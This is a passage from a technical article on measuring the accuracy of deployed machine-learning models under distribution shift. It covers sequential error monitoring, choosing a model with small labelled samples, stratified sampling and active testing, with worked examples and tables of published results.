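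Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced a method in 2022 that limits the total chance of a false alarm however often someone checks. It works as follows:

1. From labelled source data, compute an upper limit on the model's original error rate.
2. After each new target label, update the average error since monitoring began and compute a lower limit on it. These lower limits are wide enough to hold at every step at once with a chosen probability.
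3. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus a tolerance that the user has set.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* compares this method, which received one true label per step, with a version that also received machine-made labels for 15 further inputs per step. In a test on images with gradually increasing noise, the true average error passed the limit at step 600. The labels-only method raised its alarm at about step 800 and the combined method at about step 760, while a method without true labels raised none during the test. In a question-answering test, the error passed the limit at step 280, and the labels-only method raised its alarm at about step 530 and the combined method at about step 500. So the labels-only method needed 200 to 250 true labels after the limit was passed, and the combined method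 needed 30 to 40 fewer. The default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, and allowing a smaller chance would have meant longer delays.

All these delays depend on how long the model had been doing well. Suppose its error rate jumps from 10% to 30% and the tolerance is 5 points. After 200 steps at 10%, the average error takes another 67 steps to pass 15%, even with no random error, and after 2,000 steps it takes another 667. A team that monitors a model for years should restart the average regularly and divide the false-alarm allowance among the restarts, or use one of the newer tests that track the current error rate.

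Label-free alarms can help decide when to label more. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, which monitors disagreement between models and provably detects deterioration under certain assumptions about the shift. A change in the inputs alone is a poor trigger because it doesn't always lower accuracy. In *When to Trust a PFN*, a model for predicting income from census data was 9.5 points more accurate on women than on men, even though the men were its source data. No label-free alarm can detect a change in the labels alone, so the team still needs some labels on a fixed schedule. It should also record which labels an alarm prompted, because including them in a yearly average without reweighting would make the bad weeks count for too much.

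## Choosing between models with a small labelled sample

A developer who needs a model for new data usually has many candidates. Developers train neural networks with many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate (how far each training step changes the model), and save copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, at intervals during training. Methods that adapt a model to unlabelled target data add more settings to try. The developer can deploy only one candidate, and a simple way to choose it is to run every candidate on a labelled target sample and take the one with the most correct predictions.

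### Ranking models without labels

The alternative is a *validator*, a score that ranks candidates without target labels. A validator does not have to estimate anyone's accuracy. It only has to give its best score to a good model. Common validators include:

- *source accuracy*, measured on held-back source data, sometimes with importance weighting (as in a version called DEV);
- *entropy*, which measures how undecided a model's predictions are on the target and favours confident models;
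- *consistency*, which favours models whose predictions stay the same after small changes to an image, such as blur;
- *soft neighbourhood density* (SND), which favours models that place target images in tight groups and give each group the same prediction.

A model that confidently assigns every image to the same class gets an excellent score on the last three. Such models occur in practice. Cygert and colleagues tested TENT, an adaptation method that works by reducing entropy, on corrupted photographs and used entropy to choose its settings. The chosen settings gave 5.3% accuracy, compared with 60.2% for the best available. They advise developers without labels to avoid a validator that measures what the adaptation method already optimises.

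A validator can also work well for one adaptation algorithm and badly for another. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, tested 13 validators on medical images, scoring how well each ranked checkpoints with a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one. On one pair of eye-scan types, the same validator ranked one algorithm's checkpoints well (0.88) but tended to rank another's in reverse (−0.42). On brain scans, error on the source data had a correlation of 0.57 with target accuracy within a single algorithm, but −0.04 across checkpoints from nine algorithms. Part of that drop comes from keeping only each algorithm's ten best-scoring checkpoints in the nine-algorithm comparison, since a narrower range of scores tends to weaken a correlation. Still, a validator like this gives little help to a developer choosing between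 algorithms.

### What 100 labels achieved

Salvador and colleagues compared four validators with three ways of using target labels in *partial domain adaptation*, where the target contains only some of the source's classes. They ran six adaptation methods and an unadapted model on two image collections. Office-Home shows household and office objects in four styles, such as clip art and photographs, and VisDA pairs computer-generated source images with real target photographs. The table shows the selection gap relative to the full-label oracle, averaged over the 14 combinations of method and collection.

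| Basis for the choice | Average gap (points) | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random target labels | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| 50 random target labels | 2.7 | 12.2 |
| One target label per class (25 or 6 labels) | 5.8 | 16.0 |
| SND | 8.0 | 30.4 |
| Entropy | 8.5 | 22.3 |
| Source accuracy | 8.5 | 23.4 |
| DEV | 10.9 | 25.3 |

With 100 labels, the selected model's accuracy was within 1 point of the oracle's in 7 of the 14 cases and within 1.6 points in 11. The largest gap was for the method MPOT on Office-Home, which reached 73.06% with 100 labels and 77.31% with the oracle. The best pairing of a method with a validator still lost 5 to 6 points, though Salvador and colleagues judged it the only one that did reasonably well on both collections.

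These results are less precise than they look in the table. Salvador and colleagues searched for settings on only one of the 12 Office-Home transfers, apparently with a single draw of 100 labels, and then used those settings on the other 11, so an unlucky draw could lower the average. They also tried each combination of settings only once during the search, then retrained the best combinations with new random seeds. On VisDA, MPOT's accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 5 points, far more than the 0.3 points it lost by relying on 100 labels.

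Cygert and colleagues studied *test-time adaptation*, in which a model keeps adjusting itself as unlabelled target images arrive. They tuned six methods on five image collections, trying 8 or 16 combinations of settings per method. In 20 of the 30 cases, the settings chosen using labels for 100 random images had an accuracy within 1 point of the oracle's, and the average shortfall was below 1 point. The largest shortfall was 3.7 points, for EATA on the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C, where accuracy was 32.3% with 100 labels and 36.0% with the oracle.

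One strategy that needs no target labels, tuning the settings on a different labelled dataset and carrying them over, was competitive with using 100 target labels. In the paper's head-to-head count, it matched or beat 100 labels in 17 of the 30 cases, while 100 labels matched or beat it in 14. But it sometimes failed badly. For EATA on ImageNet-C, it chose settings that gave 14.6% accuracy, below the unadapted model's 18.0%, and for another method it lost 14 points on a different collection. Its average loss was nearly 2 points, about twice that of 100 labels. Settings carried over from another dataset are therefore often slightly better, and target labels are mainly useful for preventing a collapse in accuracy.

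The risk of collapse grew when adaptation ran longer. On a sequence of images ten times as long, the carried-over settings for TENT gave 28.7%, against 60.4% for the oracle. Cygert and colleagues did not report results for the 100-label strategy in that test.

Choosing with a small sample can also slightly reduce accuracy when the candidates barely differ. On ImageNet-V2, where the shift is mild, using 100 labels to choose TENT's settings gave 57.7% accuracy, while the unadapted model scored 58.7%. A developer should include the unadapted model among the candidates, and perhaps prefer it unless another is clearly more accurate.

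Xiong and colleagues tested a harder case, with fewer labels and far more candidates. They trained ten adaptation algorithms on brain scans, chest X-rays and eye scans, and saved 150 checkpoints of each algorithm for every transfer from one dataset to another. A brain-scan transfer had about 1,350 candidates. They then selected by accuracy on 5 to 25 labelled brain scans, or on 1% to 5% of the target set for the other images, and repeated each draw ten times. For comparison, they averaged the predictions of the checkpoints that the validators had picked from each algorithm (*ensembling*). The table shows balanced accuracy in per cent.

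| Basis for the choice | Brain scans (5 transfers) | Other images (6 transfers) | All 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest labelling budget | 79.0 | 71.3 | 74.8 |
| Largest labelling budget | 84.6 | 75.3 | 79.5 |
| Best validator for each transfer | 85.2 | 72.3 | 78.2 |
| Ensembling | 87.6 | 70.1 | 78.0 |
| Full-label oracle | 92.5 | 77.9 | 84.5 |

The labels do slightly better than the best validator in the last column, but the comparison understates their advantage because Xiong and colleagues used target labels to find the best validator for each transfer. A developer without labels would not know which of the 13 validators to trust.

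For brain scans, however, choosing a model with 25 labels gave worse results than ensembling, which used none, and fell 8 points short of the oracle. The rarity of Alzheimer's disease in some target datasets may explain part of this. The gap to the oracle was about 6 points on the two datasets where more than 40% of people had the disease, and 8 to 11 points on transfers to datasets where only about 15% did. A sample of 25 from the latter contains about four patients with the disease, and balanced accuracy gives those four as much weight as the other 21 people. Ensembling can also do badly, because it includes bad models along with good ones. On one chest X-ray transfer it scored 55.1%, compared with 77.1% when 1% of the labels were used to choose a model.

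### Why a rough measurement can still choose well

A sample of 100 labelled examples can be enough to pick a model within a point or two of the best, even though at 80% accuracy each model's score has a standard error of 4 points. This is because every candidate is scored on the same examples. If the sample happens to be easy, all the scores rise together and the ranking hardly changes.

To see how much this helps, take two models A and B and subtract B's score from A's on each example. The result is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. Let $d$ be the share of examples on which exactly one model is right, and $\Delta$ the difference in accuracy. The average result is $\Delta$. The squared result is 1 on a share $d$ of the examples and 0 elsewhere, so its average is $d$. The variance of one result is the average square minus the square of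 the average, or $d - \Delta^2$, and the standard error of the measured difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose model A is 81% accurate, model B is 79% accurate, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of examples. If the developer tests both models on the same 100 labelled examples, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is $\sqrt{(0.10 - 0.0004)/100} = 3.2$ points. Testing each model on its own sample of 100 would raise the standard error to 5.7 points. Separate samples would need about 320 labels per model, or 640 in all, to match the precision of the shared 100.

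A shared sample still cannot show reliably that A is better. A standard requirement is a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the models are equal and detects the real difference 80% of the time. For this, $\Delta$ must be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the false alarms plus 0.84 for the detection rate), which gives

$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,(d-\Delta^2)}{\Delta^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.0996}{0.0004} \approx 1{,}950.$$

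With separate samples, each model would need about 6,300 labels. A quick version of the test uses only the examples that exactly one model gets right. In the example from the first section, A alone was right on 6 and B alone on 3. A fair coin gives at least 6 heads in 9 throws 25% of the time, so a lead of this size is weak evidence that A is better.

But a developer who has to deploy one of the two models does not need proof. The table shows the results of choosing the model that scores higher on 100 labels and breaking ties at random, again with $d = 0.10$.

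| True difference in accuracy | Chance of taking the worse model | Average accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 38% | 0.4 points |
| 2 points | 26% | 0.5 points |
| 5 points | 5% | 0.3 points |
| 8 points | 0.3% | below 0.1 points |

The developer often picks the worse model when the two are close in accuracy, but then loses very little accuracy, and rarely picks the worse one when the difference is large. The average loss is greatest when the true difference is about three quarters of the standard error of the measured difference, and even then it is only about 0.17 standard errors. With 100 labels, that maximum is half a percentage point in this example. It is only 0.9 points even for two very different models, where exactly one of them is right on 30% of examples.

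### The case against small validation sets

Oliver and colleagues, who gave the 20,000-label figure, doubted that small validation sets could separate training methods. To test whether comparing methods on the same examples would help, they subtracted one method's error rate from those of the others on each of their ten validation sets. With about 100 images per set, the differences still varied more from set to set than the methods truly differed.

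The formula for paired samples is consistent with their results. If exactly one of a pair of their models is right on 5% of images ($d$ = 5%), the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 2.2 points with 100 labels, which is about the gap between the best and worst of the five methods. Distinguishing the best from the runner-up, which is 0.28 points behind, would take about 50,000 labels. Pairing helps only to the extent that the models fail on the same examples. Two models with error rates of 5.5% and unrelated mistakes would have $d$ of about 10%, so a shared sample would give no more precision than two separate samples of the same size.

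So a researcher who wants to publish that one method beats another should take the objection seriously, but it matters less to someone choosing a model to use. Taking the runner-up instead of the best of those five methods loses 0.28 points, and even the worst choice loses only 2.3. Oliver and colleagues had tuned all five carefully, so none of them did very badly. In the adaptation studies, some settings were 20 points or more below the best, and 100 labels are enough to find and avoid those.

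Their warning about methods that need heavy tuning holds up better, because tuning produces a lot of candidates.

### More candidates need more labels

Each additional candidate gives luck another chance. A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose the candidates' true accuracies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation $\sigma$. After removing the luck that all candidates share, each score has its own random error with standard deviation $\tau = \sqrt{d/2n}$, since half of the variance of a difference belongs to each model. Let $m$ be the average height of the largest of $K$ random draws from a standard bell curve (1.54 for ten draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000). The best candidate is then on average $m\sigma$ above the mean, while the highest scorer's true accuracy is only $m\sigma^2/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$ above it. The average selection gap is the difference:

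$$m\,\sigma\left(1 - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}\right).$$

For $\sigma = 5$ points and $d = 0.10$, this gives the following gaps in percentage points:

| Candidates | 25 labels | 100 labels | 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The middle column is close to what Salvador, Cygert and their colleagues observed with 100 labels. The model behind the table is crude, since real pools often contain a cluster of good candidates and a tail of collapsed ones, but it shows that the gap grows slowly with the number of candidates and shrinks quickly with the number of labels.

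Guaranteeing a choice close to the best takes more labels than getting a good result on average. Suppose the developer wants to be 95% sure of ending up within 5 points of the best candidate. Any candidate more than 5 points behind must then have only a small chance of overtaking the best one, and the developer can divide the permitted 5% equally among the $K-1$ rivals. If a bell curve exceeds $z$ standard errors with probability $0.05/(K-1)$, the required number of labels is $n = z^2(d-\Delta^2)/\Delta^2$, with $\Delta = 0.05$. That is about 110 labels for two candidates, 250 for ten, 420 for 100 and 590 for 1,000. Going from ten candidates to 1,000 takes only 2.4 times as many labels, because the number grows roughly with the logarithm of $K$. Tightening the margin increases the number much more. Staying within 2 points takes about 1,600 labels for ten candidates and 3,800 for 1,000.

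The same effect may also appear in Salvador and colleagues' results. JUMBOT and MPOT had by far the most combinations of settings to choose from, 135 and 240, and with 50 labels they lost 12.2 and 7.4 points on Office-Home, more than any other method. But they lost only 1.2 and 0.3 points on VisDA, so the number of combinations is not the whole explanation.

It therefore helps to remove clearly poor models before using any target labels. For three methods, Salvador and colleagues discarded runs whose source accuracy was below 90% of the unadapted model's. On one VisDA transfer, the JUMBOT model that SND selected had an accuracy of 12.0% without this filter and 66.4% with it. Such a filter can discard a model that is poor on the source but good on the target, so the threshold should be lenient.

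### Why the winner's score is too high

The model that scores highest on a sample is usually both good and lucky, so its score tends to overstate its true accuracy. Suppose ten candidates all have a true accuracy of 80%, and on 10% of examples exactly one of any two candidates is right. With 100 labels, the highest score will average about 83.4%. With 100 candidates it will average 85.6%, and with 1,000 about 87.2%. If the candidates' true accuracies instead have a standard deviation of 5 points, as in the table above, the bias is smaller but still 1.4 points for ten candidates and 3.0 points for 1,000.

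The usual confidence interval assumes that the evaluator picked the model before seeing the scores, so it does not account for the effect of choosing a model by its score. The evaluator can avoid this problem by drawing a fresh random sample after the choice and reporting the accuracy on that sample. With 200 labels, for example, an evaluator can use 100 to choose and 100 to report. The choice will be slightly worse than with all 200, but the reported accuracy will be right on average, with a margin of about ±8 points at 80% accuracy.

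If the developer cannot get fresh labels, they can widen the interval as in the earlier comparison of ten hospitals. For ten candidates at 80% accuracy and 100 labels, the widened interval is ±11 points. It is valid whichever model is chosen, although its centre is still too high.

Reusing one sample has the same effect as comparing a long list of candidates. If a team tries ten new variants every month on the same 100 examples, it has compared 120 variants after a year. The bias gets worse if the developers look at the model's mistakes on the sample and fix those specific mistakes. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's limit of 20 queries per algorithm, mentioned earlier, restricts this kind of reuse. A team can also count its comparisons and replace the sample when the count gets high.

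This bias can enter published comparisons. For example, Xiong and colleagues selected a model for brain scans using labelled scans from the same set of about 100 on which they then scored it. If a model gets 24 of the 25 scans used for selection right and scores 85% on all 100, it gets only 61 of the other 75 right, or 81%. The lower figure is a better guide to its accuracy on new patients.

The full-label oracle probably benefits even more. If it takes the highest of about 1,350 scores on about 100 scans, its score is about 3 points too high under the simple model above. Some of the 8-point gap between the oracle and selection with 25 labels would then be luck that no selection method could reproduce on new patients. The gap between the largest budget and the oracle was only 2.6 points on the other image types, where the sets were mostly much larger, but the developer also had more labels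 there.

### Labelling the examples that separate the models

A developer can compute every prediction before buying any labels, and can then skip the examples on which all candidates agree, because these do not affect the ranking. For two models on a yes-or-no question, the developer can label a random sample of the examples on which they disagree. In the earlier case, with a 2-point gap and disagreement on 10% of examples, this reduces the number of labels needed to detect the gap reliably from about 1,950 to about 190.

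With hundreds of models and many classes, almost every example divides the candidates somehow, and the difficulty is to find the most useful ones. Methods for this are called *active model selection*. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, introduced one named CODA, which works as follows:

1. Every candidate predicts every target example. CODA adds up the predicted probabilities and takes the class with the highest total as a provisional label.
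2. For each model, it uses the provisional labels to draw up a rough table of how often the model predicts each class when another class, or the same one, is true. It treats the entries as uncertain.
3. From these tables it calculates the probability that each model is the most accurate one.
4. For each unlabelled example, it considers every possible true label and works out how much that label would narrow down the choice of the best model. It averages these gains, giving more weight to the more likely labels.
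5. It requests the true label of the example with the highest average gain, updates all the tables and returns to step 3.

If 40 models call an animal a fox and 40 call it a dog, a label will count in favour of one group and against the other. CODA also uses the label to revise its estimates of how reliable each model's other "fox" and "dog" predictions are, so it can get more information from a label than a simple count does.

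Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 tasks with between 9 and 240 candidate models each. In more than half of the tasks it found a model within 1 point of the best with fewer than 25 labels, and in more than 80% with fewer than 100. The table compares it with random labelling and two other active methods. The *most disputed* method labels the example on which the models' averaged prediction is least certain. ModelSelector keeps a probability for each model and raises it whenever the model predicts a label correctly.

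| Method | Average gap, 50 labels (points) | Average gap, 100 labels (points) | Largest gap, 100 labels (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labelling | 2.1 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Most disputed | 1.9 | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| ModelSelector | 1.8 | 0.9 | 6.3 |
| CODA | 0.7 | 2.7 | 56.0 |

In the random labelling row, the model chosen with 100 labels was again about 1 point below the best. Kay and colleagues averaged each result over five draws, and none of the 26 average gaps exceeded 3.3 points.

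CODA clearly did best with 50 labels. Its average with 100 labels would be 0.5 points without CoLA, a language test on which it chose a model that gives the same answer to every question. Kay and colleagues explain that one class was much more common than the other, but CODA estimated the classes to be more balanced than they were and so misjudged a heavily biased model. A similar problem on a task about toxic comments left CODA 2.8 points behind the best model. Kay and colleagues describe these failures as exceptional and note that CODA did well on other unbalanced data. However, a developer with a single task cannot know beforehand whether it is one of the exceptions.

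A newer test is less favourable to active methods in general. In *AgentSSL*, Lin, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents write programs that train image classifiers from a few labelled and many unlabelled images. They grouped the resulting classifiers, together with others from human-designed methods, into 35 pools of 195 to 1,401 candidates. These pools are more varied than those in earlier tests because the programs differ in their whole approach, not just in their settings.

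Choosing models with at most 25 labels per pool left much smaller gaps than choosing them by label-free scores. Labelling random examples was hard to beat, and it had the smallest average gap on the pools of human-designed methods. But its gap varied more between draws, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points, compared with 1.7 for ModelSelector and zero for CODA, which always selects the same examples to label. On one set of retinal images, CODA and ModelSelector both found the best program with fewer than 25 labels, then switched after 40 labels to one whose accuracy was 30% worse.

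Lin and colleagues expect selection to become more of a bottleneck as agents improve, because an agent that writes more programs can widen the gap between the best program and the one a developer picks without labels. A larger pool requires only moderately more labels by the calculation above, so selection with a labelled sample should degrade less than selection with a validator as the pool grows.

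Active selection is most attractive when labels are so expensive that a developer can afford only 25 or 50. The developer should also label another 25 to 30 randomly chosen examples and use them to compare the selected model with a safe alternative, such as the unadapted model. A sample of that size would almost certainly expose a failure like the one on CoLA. Random labels are also needed to report the selected model's accuracy, because CODA mostly selects examples on which the candidates disagree, and accuracy on those examples is a poor guide to accuracy on the target as a whole.

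## Choosing which examples to label

An evaluator measuring a single model's accuracy can also choose examples deliberately, as long as the calculation corrects for the choice. If a model reading X-rays is right on nearly all the ones it is confident about, labelling one more of those will hardly change the estimate. Labelling the ones it is uncertain about is more informative, but an estimate based on those alone would be far too low.

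### Stratified sampling

*Stratified sampling*, a standard technique in surveys, works as follows:

1. Divide the target examples into groups, using something known about all of them, such as the model's confidence.
2. Label a random sample from each group.
3. Compute the model's accuracy within each group.
4. Average these accuracies, weighting each group by its share of the target.

The draws within each group are random, so the estimate is right on average even if the model's confidence is uninformative. Kumar and Raj, in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, explain the gain with an extreme case. If the model were always right in some groups and always wrong in the others, one label per group would give its exact accuracy. Real groups are mixed, but fewer labels are needed when they are closer to this extreme.

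Let $W_h$ be the share of the target in group $h$, $p_h$ the model's accuracy there, and $n_h$ the number of labels. The variance of the estimate is

$$\sum_h \frac{W_h^2\,p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}.$$

*Proportional allocation* gives each group its share of the $n$ labels, so $n_h = nW_h$ and the variance becomes $\frac1n\sum_h W_h\,p_h(1-p_h)$. For a simple random sample it is $p(1-p)/n$, and

$$p(1-p) = \sum_h W_h\,p_h(1-p_h) + \sum_h W_h(p_h-p)^2.$$

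Proportional allocation removes the last term, which measures how much accuracy differs between groups. The term cannot be negative, so proportional allocation is never worse than random sampling, apart from rounding.

*Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, minimises the variance. One more label in group $h$ reduces the variance by about $W_h^2\,p_h(1-p_h)/n_h^2$. If this reduction is larger in one group than in another, moving a label there helps, so at the optimum it is the same in all groups. That requires

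$$n_h \propto W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)},$$

and the variance is then $\frac1n\left(\sum_h W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}\right)^2$.

Suppose a model makes high-confidence predictions on 80% of a hospital's X-rays, and 95% of those predictions are correct. It makes low-confidence predictions on the other 20%, and half of those are correct, so its overall accuracy is 86%.

| Method | Confident X-rays labelled | Unsure X-rays labelled | Standard error (points) | Labels needed to match 100 random ones |
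|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | about 80 | about 20 | 3.5 | 100 |
| Proportional allocation | 80 | 20 | 3.0 | 73 |
| Neyman allocation | 64 | 36 | 2.7 | 63 |

Neyman allocation requires the weights, because an evaluator who just counted the correct predictions among those 100 labels would get an accuracy of about 79% instead of 86%. The savings depend on a large difference in accuracy between the groups. If the model were right on 90% of the confident X-rays and 80% of the unsure ones, proportional allocation would save less than 2% of the labels.

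To compute a standard error from the sample, Kumar and Raj replace $p_h$ with the measured accuracy and $n_h$ in the denominator with $n_h - 1$. Each group therefore needs at least two labels, and preferably many more. If all the labelled predictions in a group are right, the formula wrongly treats the group's accuracy as known exactly, as the Wald interval does.

### What stratification saves in practice

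Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, tested both allocations on 34 image-classification tasks, using a CLIP model that had not been trained on those tasks. They divided the examples into ten groups by either the model's confidence or the probability that a larger CLIP model gave to the first model's answers. The table summarises their results as the number of labels needed to match 100 labels on randomly chosen examples.

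| Allocation and source of the groups | Median task | Best task | Worst task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, own confidence | 76 | 57 | 102 |
| Neyman, own confidence | 96 | 43 | 138 |
| Proportional, larger model | 61 | 18 | 102 |
| Neyman, larger model | 76 | 11 | 155 |

Neyman allocation did worse here than proportional allocation on the median task, although it is optimal in theory. It requires the accuracy within each group, which the researchers had to guess from confidence. On one collection of photographs, they guessed that the model made almost no mistakes in the most confident group, so they gave that group too few labels. When they used the model's own confidence, Neyman allocation was worse than random sampling on 14 of the 34 tasks. The values of 102 for proportional allocation are close enough to 100 that the difference could be simulation noise.

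Fogliato and colleagues got better results from Neyman allocation by first correcting the larger model's confidence, which lowered the median to 54. But they made the correction using labels for half of each dataset, and an evaluator with those labels would already know the accuracy very precisely.

Distribution shift makes the guesses worse. In the hospital example, suppose the model's confidence is 99% in the confident group and 50% in the rest, and the evaluator uses these figures as estimates of accuracy. Neyman allocation then puts 44 of 100 labels in the confident group. If the model's accuracy there has dropped to 70%, the resulting estimate is only as precise as one from about 70 randomly chosen examples. With proportional allocation, it would be as precise as one from 103.

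Fogliato and colleagues saw this on wildlife camera photographs when they adjusted the model's confidence on data like its training data, then estimated accuracy on images from new locations. Stratification helped less on those images than on familiar data, and Neyman allocation was often worse than random sampling. They recommend proportional allocation as the default, which seems right, particularly under shift.

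An evaluator can also learn the groups' variances while labelling. Kumar and Raj propose an iterative version of Neyman allocation, and *TS-Neyman* (2026) chooses where to label next with Thompson sampling, a method that draws plausible values for unknown quantities and acts as if they were true. Learning the variances this way avoids relying on the model's confidence, but letting early results decide how many labels a group gets can bias the accuracy estimate. Suppose the model's true accuracy in a group is 90%. The evaluator labels five examples, stops if the model got all five right, and otherwise labels 20 more. The estimate is 94.7% on average, because a perfect start is recorded as 100% while any other start is averaged with 20 more results.

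A simple remedy is to label in two rounds. The evaluator uses the results of a pilot round to decide how to allocate labels in the main round, then computes a separate estimate from each round and averages the two with weights fixed in advance.

### Active testing

*Active testing* gives every example its own chance of selection. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, use a *surrogate*, another model that predicts the true labels and so indicates where the tested model is likely to be wrong. The *loss* on an example is a measure of how bad the prediction is. For accuracy, it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. The procedure is:

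1. Train the surrogate, for instance on the original training data.
2. For each unlabelled target example, use the surrogate to compute the expected loss. For accuracy, this is 1 minus the probability that the surrogate gives to the tested model's answer.
3. Draw an example at random, with probability proportional to its expected loss.
4. Label it and record its loss, along with a weight that depends on how likely the draw was.
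5. Retrain the surrogate with the new label if that is affordable, and return to step 2.
6. When the budget runs out, average the weighted losses.

Without the weights, the estimated error rate would be too high, because the procedure looks for mistakes. If example $i$ out of $N$ has probability $q_i$ of selection, its *importance weight* is $1/(Nq_i)$. An example with half the usual chance of selection counts double. The average weighted loss is then

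$$\sum_i q_i \times \frac{\text{loss}_i}{Nq_i} = \frac1N\sum_i \text{loss}_i,$$

which is the average loss on the full test set. This assumes that the evaluator can draw an example more than once. For draws without repetition, Kossen and colleagues give the $m$-th of $M$ labels the weight

$$1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q}-1\right),$$

where $q$ is the chance that the chosen example had at that step. With uniform sampling, $q = 1/(N-m+1)$ and every weight is 1.

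If the evaluator somehow knew the loss on every example and sampled in proportion to it, each weighted loss would equal the average loss, and one label would be enough. Kossen and colleagues conclude that sampling in proportion to the *expected* loss is the best anyone can do when the true loss is unknown. For accuracy, that is wrong. Let $e_i$ be the chance that the model is wrong on example $i$, and $r$ the overall error rate. The variance of one weighted loss is

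$$\frac1N\sum_i\frac{e_i}{Nq_i} - r^2.$$

Sampling in proportion to $e_i$ makes $Nq_i = e_i/r$. If every example has some chance of being wrong, each term in the sum equals $r$ and the variance is $r(1-r)$. This is the same as for random sampling, so using the surrogate does not reduce the variance.

The variance is smallest when $q_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{e_i}$. In the hospital example, this rule would put about 56 of 100 labels on X-rays the model is confident about and 44 on those it is unsure about, and 69 labels chosen this way would estimate accuracy as precisely as 100 random ones. Stratified sampling would need 73 labels with proportional allocation and 63 with Neyman allocation, so it can estimate accuracy as well with simpler calculations.

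Active testing makes more sense for losses that vary widely. Most of Kossen and colleagues' experiments estimated *cross-entropy*, which heavily penalises a model for being confidently wrong. Active testing with several trained networks as the surrogate needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on simpler image collections and about half as many on CIFAR-100. Kossen and colleagues found similar savings for accuracy on CIFAR-10, possibly because they set a minimum chance of selection for every example, which moves the sampling towards the square-root rule.

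### When the surrogate is confidently wrong

Suppose the surrogate estimates a 0.1% chance of a mistake on each confident X-ray, when the true chance is 5%, and correctly estimates a 50% chance on each unsure one. If the evaluator samples in proportion to these estimates, fewer than 1 in 100 labels will go to confident X-rays, and each of those labels will have a weight of about 101.

With 100 labels, there is a 96% chance that the sample includes no mistake on a confident X-ray. The estimated accuracy then averages about 90%, when the true accuracy is 86%. In the other 4% of cases, a single mistake with a weight of 101 produces an estimated accuracy of about −11%. The estimates average out to 86%, so the method is unbiased, but an evaluator who runs it once will almost always get an answer that is too high. If the confident X-rays could never be selected, the estimate would stay near 90%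 however many labels the evaluator collected, because weighting cannot account for examples that are never sampled.

Kossen and colleagues therefore give every example at least a fifth of the chance it would have under uniform sampling. In the hospital example, 16 of the 100 labels then go to confident X-rays, whose weights are at most 5. This prevents the absurd estimates, but the 100 labels are still only as good as labels for 59 randomly chosen X-rays.

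Mixing in more uniform sampling protects better. If the evaluator draws each example uniformly with probability one half and otherwise follows the surrogate, no weight can exceed 2. Even with this badly wrong surrogate, 77 labels would then match 100 random ones. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, choose the mixture by how reliable the uncertainty scores are, and design it so that the estimate is never worse than one from uniform sampling.

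The accuracy of the estimates also depends on the surrogate. When Kossen and colleagues trained a network on only 250 images of clothing and used it as its own surrogate, the estimates were worse than those from random sampling. A random forest, a much simpler kind of model, gave the best estimates of all the surrogates they tried, apparently because it made different mistakes from the network. Under distribution shift, a surrogate trained on the same source data as the tested model can easily share its mistakes. These experiments do not show how often that happens, because the training and test images came from the same collections.

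Their use of the median squared error over many runs also makes active testing look safer than it is, because a median barely changes if a few runs go badly wrong. In the example with weights of 101, the worst 4% of runs would not show up in the median.

### Results for language models

Retraining a surrogate after each label is impractical when the surrogate is a large language model. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and leave the surrogate unchanged. They tested this on Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters on four text-classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech. Over budgets of 1 to 400 labels, the median reduction in error compared with random sampling was 32%. Reductions were typically between 25% and 50%, and sometimes reached 80%.

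They measured squared error, which is inversely proportional to the number of random labels, so a 32% reduction means that 100 actively chosen labels are as good as about 147 random ones. However, they were estimating a logarithmic loss, and the savings for accuracy could be smaller.

The 7-billion-parameter surrogate also worked for the model ten times its size. Sampling worked even with only the surrogate's uncertainty, without running the tested model on every example. This saves a lot of computation if the tested model takes a lot of computation to run.

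Active testing failed on one set of film reviews when the 70-billion-parameter model served as both surrogate and tested model, because of wrong labels. Berrada and colleagues found that 75% of the 45 reviews with the highest loss under the tested model were mislabelled. Active testing worked again after they removed the 136 reviews with the highest losses, about two thirds of which were mislabelled. An evaluator cannot filter a new target this way beforehand, because its labels do not exist yet. An evaluator who uses active testing should have a second person check the labels with the largest weighted losses, and also some of the others, so that the corrections do not all favour the model.

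Berrada and colleagues also estimate the error from a single run by bootstrapping the weighted losses. Their nominal 95% intervals for the error contained the true value 88% of the time overall, and about 94% of the time in most settings after 100 labels. But the bootstrap can only reuse losses already in the sample, so it would not account for mistakes on confident X-rays in the 96% of cases above where the sample contains none.

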